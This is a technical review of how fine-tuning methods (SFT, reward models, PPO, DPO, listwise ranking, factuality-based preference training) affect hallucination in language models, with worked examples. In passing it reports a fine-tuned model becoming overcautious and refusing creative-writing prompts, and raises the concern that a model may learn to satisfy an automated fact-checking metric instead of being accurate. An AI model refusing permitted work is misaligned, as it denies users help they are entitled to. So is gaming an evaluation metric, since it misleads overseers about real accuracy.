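Kaplan and colleagues doubt that the cause is a habit of guessing. They invented places and taught the small Qwen model which country each was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 after it learned a million codes. With 10,000 places, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more like real ones.

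Codes did less damage than names, though both were equally new to the model, which suggests that it wasn't just learning to answer without knowing. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored ones. In their mathematical account, a training step on a new place changes the scores for an old one in proportion to the overlap between the network's internal representations of the two. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the model's score for Greece as the location of Milan, while learning that a code is in Greece has little effect on it.

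This is good evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence about guessing. The model had previously answered every test question correctly, and abstaining was not an option, so its score would not have dropped if it had become more likely to guess about unfamiliar places. Training on codes may also teach a model to guess only about codes. The result doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that answers to unfamiliar questions followed the demonstrations, because a model can forget some facts and also guess more freely about others.

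Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the effect of unknown facts depends on how they are distributed across types of fact, as well as on their number. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on the birth years, death years, universities and fields of study of invented people. When every training fact of one type, such as field of study, was new, accuracy on that type fell by more than half. A few new facts did much less damage if the training data also included known facts of the same type. The damage spread more to questions that shared words with the training questions than to questions with a similar meaning. As in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, the model paid less attention to people's names. Dang and colleagues checked the key results on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

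The damage looks smaller with ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 demonstrations from Alpaca, the data set that Schulman had criticized. Its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the best level seen in any run, but only 2.6 points below where it had started. In the main experiment, they cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2 by penalizing the model for moving away from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, using only demonstrations.

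That fix complicates comparisons between SFT and ranking. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning stage used for InstructGPT contains a similar penalty. A model trained on rankings may retain factual knowledge because of the penalty, not because its training included worse answers.

### Demonstrations that the model already knows

The SFT runs in all these studies compare one set of demonstrations with another. None of them adds rejected answers, so we can't tell from them whether leaving rejected answers out causes hallucination. If that omission were enough to cause it, training on known facts should also have increased hallucination, and it mostly didn't. The experiments isolate the effect of unfamiliar content. A developer who could match the demonstrations to the model's knowledge might therefore avoid the increase without ranking answers.

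Removing unknown facts works when each demonstration contains a single fact. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, accuracy barely fell between the best stopping point and 50 epochs. Real demonstrations are harder to sort because one answer may contain nine known facts and three unknown ones.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested Recall Rewrite, a method that removes claims the model doesn't know from its training demonstrations. They used 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and other contributors to the Open Assistant project. A larger model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, breaks each demonstration into claims and writes five questions about every factual one. The model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The larger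 model then rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the original and rewritten demonstrations and asked it for biographies of 500 people. They compared Recall Rewrite with UNITcut, an earlier filter by Wu and colleagues that removes claims that the model gives a low probability. The unsupported claims in the table are calculated from the other figures.

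| Demonstrations | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but it also removed half of the supported ones, mainly because the model refused half the requests. Most of those refusals seem appropriate, since almost all of them concerned people the ordinary SFT model had made things up about. UNITcut's smaller gain is in some ways more informative, because abstention can't explain it. UNITcut removed about a third of the unsupported claims while barely increasing refusals or reducing true statements. On a second test, with 500 subjects from many fields, the share of claims that were supported rose from 76.6% to 81.2% with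 UNITcut and 84.2% with Recall Rewrite. FLAME, a method that trains on the model's own answers without checking them, did not improve results on either test.

Recall Rewrite both removes unknown claims and adds refusals. To separate the two effects, Becker and colleagues trained on 1,777 answers and 302 refusals each time and varied only which factual claims the answers kept. With only known claims, the model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and 51.8% of its claims were supported. With half the claims unknown, it refused 13, and 39.5% of its claims were supported. With all of them unknown, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported.

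The same 302 refusals thus had a large effect in one run and hardly any in the others. Kang and colleagues' random control suggests this is because a model can learn to refuse questions it doesn't know the answer to only if the demonstrations don't also answer such questions. It is less clear why demonstrations that were half unknown were as bad as those that were entirely unknown, since Gekhman and colleagues had found a steady decline as the unknown share grew. By Recall Rewrite's own test, Qwen 3 already knew 79% of the factual claims in the original demonstrations, so removing the unknown fifth may matter more than its size suggests. The answers in the three runs also differed in length, and Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model.

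They also compared the remedy with ranking, though not in a controlled way. After ordinary SFT of the pretrained OLMo 3 7B on the Open Assistant data, 37.3% of the claims in its biographies were supported, and Recall Rewrite raised this to 47.3%. The developers' own published versions, trained on different data, scored 30.7% after SFT and 45.7% after DPO. Recall Rewrite therefore reached about the same share as SFT followed by DPO. But DPO raised the number of supported claims from 4,638 to 5,230, while Recall Rewrite reduced it from 5,347 to 3,730.

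### The price of finding out what a model knows

The people who write demonstrations can find out what the model knows, contrary to Goldberg's objection, but it takes a lot of work. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their question set, and every question had a short answer that software could check. Recall Rewrite also needs a second, stronger model at nearly every step, and Becker and colleagues describe it as more useful for diagnosis than as a complete method for preparing large training sets. A developer would have to repeat the sorting for each new pretrained model, since each knows different things. Even so, Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 aligned the model's instruction examples with what it had learned in pretraining.

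The rewritten demonstrations had little effect on Qwen 3's general ability. Its average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9. However, it became too cautious in some cases, refusing 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for creative writing that didn't call for factual accuracy.

Training a model only on the facts it knows best also reduces accuracy. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 43.6% after training on maybe-known facts and 40.5% after training on highly known ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that training on highly known facts alone cut accuracy on weakly known facts from roughly 16% to below 5%, while training on a mixture of highly known and unknown facts left it near 14%. They suggest that the model adapts to easy recall and becomes worse at retrieving facts that are harder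 to recall.

Developers may not have to sort the whole training set into known and unknown facts. Dang and colleagues trained on unknown facts first and added known ones only at the end, a method they call KnownPatch. It needs only a modest supply of facts that the model certainly knows. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Accuracy was lower when the same data was shuffled. This effect of order may explain why *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing known facts into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented models from losing old ones. However, Dang and colleagues tested KnownPatch on questions with short, checkable answers, not on the long and varied replies that a chat assistant has to give.

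## How does a ranking tell the model which answers are worse?

A ranking marks particular answers as worse than others, which a demonstration does not do. To train on a ranking, developers convert the order into numbers and use the numbers to adjust the model's probabilities. InstructGPT's developers did this in two stages, and several later methods shorten the procedure.

### From an order to a score

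Ouyang and colleagues asked a contractor to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. They then split each ranking into pairs. *K* answers give *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six and nine give 36. They dropped any pair whose answers were tied.

Their reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters and a new final layer that outputs one number instead of token probabilities. Nobody supplied the right number for any answer. Training adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict the contractors' choices. If *r* is the score, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers answer *y*_w to answer *y*_l is σ(*r*_w − *r*_l), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^−*d*). Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. The loss for one prompt is the average over its pairs:

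$$L_{\text{RM}}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the four answers in the Han Solo ranking, giving 2 to "Solo", 1 to the hedged "Solo", 0 to "I don't know" and −1 to "Rogue One".

| Gap between the scores | Number of pairs | Predicted chance of the judge's order | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73% | 0.313 |
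| 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.127 |
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.049 |

The average loss over the six pairs is about 0.207. A reward model that gave all four answers the same score would have a loss of 0.693.

For each pair, a training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's score by the same amount. This amount is proportional to the probability that the reward model assigned to the wrong order. If all four scores start equal, the push is one half for every pair. "Solo" wins all three of its pairs and gets +1.5, the hedged answer gets +0.5, "I don't know" gets −0.5 and "Rogue One" gets −1.5. The ranking therefore produces a graded signal even though it contains no numbers.

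Many pairs from one ranking share an answer. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together, which also took less computation because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

Disagreement among judges keeps the scores from growing without limit. If every judge always gave the same order, doubling the four scores would cut the loss from 0.207 to 0.070, and doubling them again would cut it further. Real contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They would agree that often if 84% of them favored the same answer in every pair, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.6. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time.

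The scores also reflect the judges' priorities. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, so InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings that put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness. They asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

### From a score to a probability

In the second stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the language model to raise this quantity:

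$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here π is the model in training and π_SFT is the model after SFT. The second term penalizes the model for giving its answers more probability than the SFT model would. Without a penalty, PPO could push the model towards text unlike anything the contractors ranked, where the reward model's scores mean little. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. They also mixed pretraining text into the training of the standard InstructGPT, because PPO alone had lowered results on some public tests. A comparison between InstructGPT and its SFT version therefore includes the effect of this extra pretraining.

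PPO uses a further network to estimate how much reward to expect, and calls the difference between actual and expected reward the advantage, *A*. If we again treat a whole answer as one choice, an SFT step moves each logit in proportion to its target minus its probability. The basic reinforcement learning step multiplies that by the advantage:

$$\Delta z_i\;\propto\;A\,(t_i-p_i)$$

The target *t* is now 1 for the answer that the model sampled. A positive advantage gives the model an SFT step on its own answer. A negative advantage reverses the step, so the logit of the sampled answer falls and the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Lowering the logit of "Rogue One" in this way makes "Solo" and "I don't know" more likely, but it also makes every other wrong title more likely. PPO also limits how far each round of updates can usefully shift a token's probability, and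 Ouyang and colleagues set this limit at 20%.

The quantity that PPO tries to maximize has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The table applies the formula to the four answers, with invented starting probabilities and β set to 1.

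| Answer | Probability after SFT | Score | Probability × e^score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solo." | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.69 |
| "I think it was Solo, but I'm not certain." | 0.10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| "I don't know." | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| "Rogue One." | 0.50 | −1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The probability of "I don't know" falls by more than half because better answers were available, even though it ranked above "Rogue One". With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, each point of reward would multiply the odds by e^50, and the exact solution would almost always give the highest-reward answer. Ouyang and colleagues stopped after 256,000 sampled answers, so their model may not have come close to that solution.

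### A score without a zero

Adding 10 to all four scores changes them to 12, 11, 10 and 9. The gaps between them and the loss, 0.207, stay the same. In the last table, every entry in the fourth column is multiplied by e^10, and so is *Z*, so the new probabilities don't change. Rafailov and colleagues prove both results for adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons therefore determine how answers to the same prompt score relative to each other, but not a score above which an answer is true.

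The rankings don't set a zero point for the reward model's scores, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores to make the contractors' demonstrations average 0. A positive score means that the reward model rates an answer above a typical demonstration, but the answer may still be false.

Suppose all four sampled answers to the Han Solo question are false: "Rogue One", "The Force Awakens", "The Mandalorian" and "The Wrath of Khan". A judge who knows the films could reasonably rank them in that order, since *Rogue One* is at least a *Star Wars* spin-off film and *The Wrath of Khan* is a *Star Trek* film. The reward model could fit this ranking with the same scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. With the same starting probabilities as in the table, training would raise "Rogue One" from 20% to 69%.

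Two things can reduce this problem in practice. The same reward model scores the answers to every prompt, so it may have learned from other prompts that confident wrong titles rank low. The sampled answers may also include "I don't know", which a judge who cares about truth will rank above all four false titles, giving the reward model a reference point. How far below that point a wrong answer must score is a separate problem.

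### Training on pairs without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues wanted to avoid both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but they accepted the aim of selecting among a model's possible answers. They write that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold but shouldn't state it in half of its replies.

They begin with the exact solution above, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

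$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reference model π_ref is normally the SFT model. *Z*(*x*) looks like an obstacle, because computing it would require a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it shifts all the answers' rewards equally, and the pairwise loss ignores such shifts. Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss makes *Z* cancel and leaves the DPO loss:

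$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The lack of a zero, which lets a false answer win, is thus also what makes DPO computable. An answer's score is now β times the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began. Writing that score as *r̂*, the gradient is

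$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the square brackets acts as an SFT update on the preferred answer, and the second subtracts an SFT update on the rejected one. The factor in front is near 1 when the model scores the rejected answer well above the preferred one, and near 0 when it scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving this factor out could cause the model to degenerate.

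For a single choice among answers, the probabilities in the two updates cancel, so the preferred answer's logit rises, the rejected answer's logit falls by the same amount, and no other logit changes. The table compares the earlier SFT step on "Solo" with a DPO step from the same starting point. The DPO step uses "Solo" as the preferred answer and "Rogue One" as the rejected one, with β and the learning rate both set to 1.

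| Answer | Before | After one SFT step | After one DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solo" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| "Rogue One" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Other titles | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

SFT lowers the total probability of wrong titles from 0.70 to 0.55, and DPO lowers it to 0.60. The step sizes are arbitrary, so the directions matter more than the amounts. SFT makes "I don't know" less likely and DPO makes it more likely, which is the difference one would hope for given the argument against imitation. But DPO also makes the other wrong titles more likely, because it pushes down only errors that appear as rejected answers, and none of these titles was in the pair.

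### When the preferred answer becomes less likely too

In this simplified step, the preferred answer always becomes more likely. In real models, both answers often become less likely during DPO. The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between their log probabilities. If the log probability of the preferred answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 3, the loss still improves. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found large falls for both kinds of answer on test data as well as on the training pairs.

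*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces the effect to the parameters that answers share. The model turns the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each token also has a vector, and the model computes the token's logit by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If those two token vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's logit more than it raises either of theirs.

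In this constructed example, the first entry of each vector represents agreement, and it is more negative for "Never" than for "No". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 0), which points towards "Yes".

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−3, 1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
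| "Yes" | (2, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The step made "No" 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. This lowered the loss, but the model now outputs "Yes".

Razin and colleagues produced the same reversal in real models by training each on a single prompt with one-token answers. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of the preferred "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. The preferred token lost at least 0.21 in every run. This was sometimes harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". In a more practical experiment, they trained a Llama 3 chat model on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations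 prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true win rate in comparisons is higher than the model's current scores imply. If the model already overrates an answer, its probability should fall even if it wins often, so a falling probability isn't always a fault.

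Two factual answers can be nearly identical, such as biographies that differ only in a birth year. If training makes both less likely, the probability could go to a third year that no judge has checked. Razin and colleagues tested agreement and refusals, not facts, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Using the whole list

Splitting a ranking into pairs isn't the only option. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on:

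$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp r(x,y_j)}$$

For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the three choices have probabilities of 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73, so the whole order has a probability of 0.31. If the scores were equal, it would be 1 in 24, or 0.04. With two answers, the formula reduces to the pairwise one. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO's substitution also works here, since *Z* cancels in every factor. The formula still has no fixed zero point for the scores, and a ranking of four false answers can train the model just as any other ranking can.

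*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same series of choices directly to the language model, in a method called PRO. PRO scores each answer by its average log probability per token, and an SFT term on the top answer keeps the writing fluent. On a public set of conversations with two ranked replies each, a separate reward model gave PRO 55.4, DPO 52.8 and SFT 48.8. Adding a third reply raised PRO's result to 58.7 when Alpaca wrote it and 68.0 when ChatGPT did. The source of the third reply mattered more than the longer list, so much of the gain may come from imitating a better model. PRO's advantage was greatest on harmlessness. Song and colleagues suggest that helpful replies are harder to improve because they require specific suggestions, and the model's knowledge of the world is limited.

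RRHF uses the same average log probability as its score but a blunter loss. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, go through every pair and add a penalty only where the model gives the worse answer the higher score:

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\,p_i-p_j)$$

Here *r* is the judge's score and *p* is the model's. Once the model ranks the answers correctly, the penalty is zero and stops lowering the scores of the worse ones. An SFT term still trains the model on the best answer, and with only one answer per prompt, RRHF is the same as SFT. The trained model's average reward was −0.96, almost the same as the −0.97 Yuan and colleagues got by sampling four answers from the original model and picking the best. RRHF may therefore mostly teach the model to reproduce its best samples.

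Using more of the ranking doesn't necessarily improve training. *LiPO* (2024) found that the list version of DPO did no better than the pairwise version. Its own method did better by also using the judge's scores to treat narrow and wide wins differently. Among newer listwise methods, *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) allows for unreliable rankings, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) takes versions of DPO that measure distance from the reference model in other ways and extends them to whole rankings.

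Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, needs scores, not an order. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and uses the group's average where PPO would use an extra network's estimate. An answer's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding 10 to every score or doubling every score doesn't change the advantages.

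GRPO's treatment of four false answers depends on how they are scored. A reward model trained on preferences will usually rate one above the rest, and that answer gets a positive advantage. A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one gives all four a 0. *RePO* (2025) notes that every advantage is then zero, which removes the training signal, and counts this as a weakness because the samples are wasted. For hallucination, this has the benefit of not reinforcing the least bad false answer.

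A lucky guess can get a large advantage. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If 1 of 16 guessed birthdays happens to be correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26.

### Showing the model its own mistakes

In their standard form, PPO and GRPO learn from answers that the model itself samples, while DPO, PRO and RRHF can also use answers from other sources. Lowering the probability of any answer matters only if the model was likely to give it. If a model gives a wrong title once in 10,000 attempts, eliminating that title frees 0.01% of the probability, while eliminating one it gives four times in ten frees 40%. Sampling finds such errors because they are common, but a person inventing bad answers may well miss them.

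The reward model also needs training on the kinds of errors it will later score. In Kang and colleagues' biography experiments, a reward model trained on Llama 2's own answers worked better than one trained on GPT-3.5's. The errors change as training proceeds, so Ouyang and colleagues say developers can repeat ranking and PPO with fresh answers. When the answer pairs for DPO come from another source, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the preferred answers first, to bring the reference model closer to that source.

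Lambert calls the need for on-policy data "not well documented", though he cites research that supports it and notes that Llama 2's developers collected preference data in 14 stages.

Sampling may miss the correct answer. If the model gives "Solo" a probability of 10%, the chance that it appears is 34% in four samples and 61% in nine. If the probability is one in a thousand, four samples will almost never include it. The judge can then only rank wrong answers, whereas a demonstration supplies the correct title directly.

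### A learner that can test its guesses

Goldberg's learning-theory argument gives a more general reason to expect some benefit from negative feedback. A learner is easier to mislead when a teacher chooses all its examples than when it can test its own guesses.

Suppose the intended rule is "name the film if you know it", but the learner has picked up "always name a film". Demonstrations in which someone correctly names a film fit both rules, so adding more of them won't show the learner which one is intended. Once the learner names a film it doesn't know and is told the answer is wrong, that correction rules out "always name a film".

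The mathematics comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learning languages from examples. Take a collection that contains every finite set of statements and one infinite set, and suppose that one of these sets contains exactly the true statements. A learner that sees only true statements has no strategy that works in every case. If it guesses the infinite set when the true set is finite, no true statement will ever show that it is wrong. If it always guesses the finite set it has seen so far, it will keep changing its guess forever when the true set is infinite. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes Gold's solution, which uses negative examples. The learner guesses the infinite set until it sees a statement labelled false, then switches to the finite sets.

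Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply this to hallucination. Their detector receives true statements one by one, can check whether a model could output a given statement, and must eventually determine correctly whether all the model's possible outputs are true. They prove that this is exactly as hard as Gold's problem, and so impossible for most collections. If the examples also include false statements labeled false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection, because the detector can classify the model as truthful until it receives a statement labeled false that the model could output.

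Karbasi and colleagues present this theorem as support for training on human feedback. It supports feedback about which answers are true, but a ranking doesn't provide that. The pair that puts "Solo" above "I think it was Solo" marks a true answer as the worse one, and a ranking of four false titles marks a false answer as the best. Goldberg's argument has the same gap, since he assumes a teacher who always answers truthfully. The theorem also applies to detectors, not the models that write the answers, sets no limit on how long a detector may take, and leaves out prompts.

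However, Karbasi and colleagues cite a related theorem by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who proved that a learner can eventually produce new, valid statements from positive examples alone, for every countable collection of languages. Training only on correct examples therefore doesn't force a learner to produce falsehoods. But a learner can avoid falsehoods by producing only a small part of what is true. Later work found that covering more of the truth is harder, and sometimes as hard as Gold's problem. A chat assistant needs this broader coverage because it has to answer whatever its users ask.

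Goldberg treats negative feedback as only part of the case for reinforcement learning and puts more weight on the argument about unknown facts. He writes that a model may guess correctly a few times and learn to make things up, but that in the long run made-up answers will score badly and the habit will fade. This also requires a scorer who can recognize made-up answers.

### How much information a ranking contains

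Four answers can be ranked in 24 orders, so a strict ranking of four carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. A ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, and a choice between two carries at most one. Even if all 33,000 of InstructGPT's ranked prompts had come with nine answers, the rankings would have held about 76 kilobytes of information, not counting the text of the answers. Disagreement among judges lowers that figure. If 84% of judges favor the same answer in a pair, one judge's choice reveals only about a third of a bit about the majority's preference. Developers also discard some information. Lambert describes early work that recorded preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a choice between two answers for training.

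A demonstration can supply less information than a ranking of four answers, or far more. If a model gives "Solo" a probability of 10%, seeing it as the answer supplies only 3.3 bits. A reply of 100 tokens, each of which the model gave a probability of one half, supplies 100 bits. Many of those bits concern wording rather than facts, which is one reason bit totals are a poor measure of usefulness. Rankings are also easier to collect, because people find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one.

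A correct demonstration teaches the model far more than a ranking does about a fact it has never learned. A birthday is one of 365 dates, so the correct date supplies 8.5 bits of information. A judge who marks one guessed date as wrong rules out only that date, which supplies about 0.004 bits. But if the model guesses the birthdays of 1,000 people, about 997 of the guesses will be wrong. A judge who can check them and prefers "I don't know" to a wrong date will reject nearly every one. The model learns hardly any birthdays from these rejections, but they all train it to guess less.

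## What happens when answers are ranked by factual accuracy?

Researchers can rank answers by how much of each is true instead of by general quality. Models trained on such rankings usually make fewer false claims, but the size of the reduction depends on who checks the facts, how much the model still says, and what the questions are about.

### How to build a factuality ranking

Checking facts by hand is slow and expensive. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite figures of about nine minutes to check one biography and about $2,000 to check a set of 505, so they automated every step.

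The model writes several answers to a prompt such as "Write a short biography of Ron Howard." Another model splits each answer into claims that can be checked separately. "Ron Howard, born in Oklahoma in 1954, directed *Solo*" contains three claims: where he was born, when he was born and that he directed the film. A checker marks each claim, and the answer's score is the share of its claims marked correct. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher score is the preferred answer.

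Suppose the model writes three biographies:

| Biography | Claims | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |

This gives three pairs for DPO, in which C beats A, C beats B, and A beats B. C, the shortest biography, wins both of its comparisons, although A contains five times as many correct facts. A model trained on many pairs like these could improve its score just by writing less, so a lower error rate is hard to interpret without also knowing the number of correct claims.

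These shares have a fixed meaning, unlike a reward model's scores, but DPO uses only their order. If A were 10% correct and B were 5% correct, DPO would still train the model to prefer A.

### Two ways to check a claim

Tian and colleagues tried two ways to check factual accuracy. One, FactScore, uses GPT-3.5 to split an answer into claims, then uses a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking to decide whether Wikipedia supports each claim.

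The other checker needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama 1 model with 7 billion parameters answers it 20 times. Software groups the matching answers, and the claim's score is the share in the largest group. If 16 of the 20 answers are "the cello", the score is 0.8. The method assumes that a model's answers vary more when they are less likely to be correct.

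A misconception that the model repeats every time also gets a high score. A claim that contradicts the model's usual answer can score high too, because the score depends on the size of the largest group of answers, even if the claim isn't in that group. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist and the model answers "the cello" 19 times out of 20, the false claim scores 0.95.

### Fewer errors, or just fewer claims?

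Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people. For each of 150 medical conditions, they sampled six answers to each of six questions. Apart from ties, this yields about 13,000 pairs for each task. They tested the models on 59 other people and 50 other conditions.

Before DPO, they ran SFT on all the sampled answers, good and bad. Their SFT baseline imitates the model's own unchecked answers, not correct demonstrations by people. The DPO model trained on the same answers, so comparing the two shows what the ranking adds. They also tested Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained on general human preferences, and two methods, ITI and DoLa, that change how the SFT model computes its answers without further training. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B.

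| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| SFT with ITI | 18.5 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| SFT with DoLa | 13.4 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, consistency check | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

With the Wikipedia check, the DPO model got 10.5% of its claims in biographies wrong, compared with 25.2% for Llama-2-chat, a 58% reduction. On medical questions, the error rate fell from 36.4% to 21.7%, a 40% reduction. Part of the difference in biographies comes from the DPO model making about six fewer claims than Llama-2-chat, including two fewer correct ones.

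Brevity can't explain the improvement over SFT, though, because the DPO model's biographies contained 40% more correct claims as well as 61% fewer wrong ones. The people in the test did not appear in the training pairs, so the model must have learned to make better use of facts from pretraining. GPT-4 also judged the DPO model's answers less conversational than the SFT model's in most comparisons, and a plainer style leaves more room for facts.

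The consistency check removed almost as many errors from the biographies but also a few correct claims. It was less reliable on medical questions. With the older Llama 1, wrong claims rose from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer, while correct ones rose from 10.8 to 12.3.

The 58% figure compares a model trained specifically to write biographies with a general assistant. When Tian and colleagues applied the same DPO training to Llama-2-chat, wrong claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1 and correct ones rose slightly, cutting the error rate by about a third. On medical questions, wrong claims fell only from 5.5 to 5.3, and correct ones fell from 9.6 to 9.4.

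FactScore both ranked the training answers and graded the finished models, so the models might have learned to satisfy FactScore rather than to be accurate. To test this, the researchers paid people to check answers from the Llama 1 models against Wikipedia. In biographies, the checkers rated 58.2% of the SFT model's claims and 84.6% of the DPO model's claims as correct, a gain of 26 points, which is about the same as the gain measured by FactScore. On medical questions, the gain was 18 points by the checkers' ratings and 27 by FactScore. Most of the improvement is therefore real, but FactScore overstated it on the medical questions.

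### Better answers from outside can make a model worse

Developers who want more accurate answers might take the preferred answer in each pair from a more accurate model. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B in *FLAME*. They gave one copy of the model a search tool that retrieved relevant documents. In biographies, 55.4% of its claims were correct with the tool, against 39.1% without it. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the biographies written with documents to those written without them.

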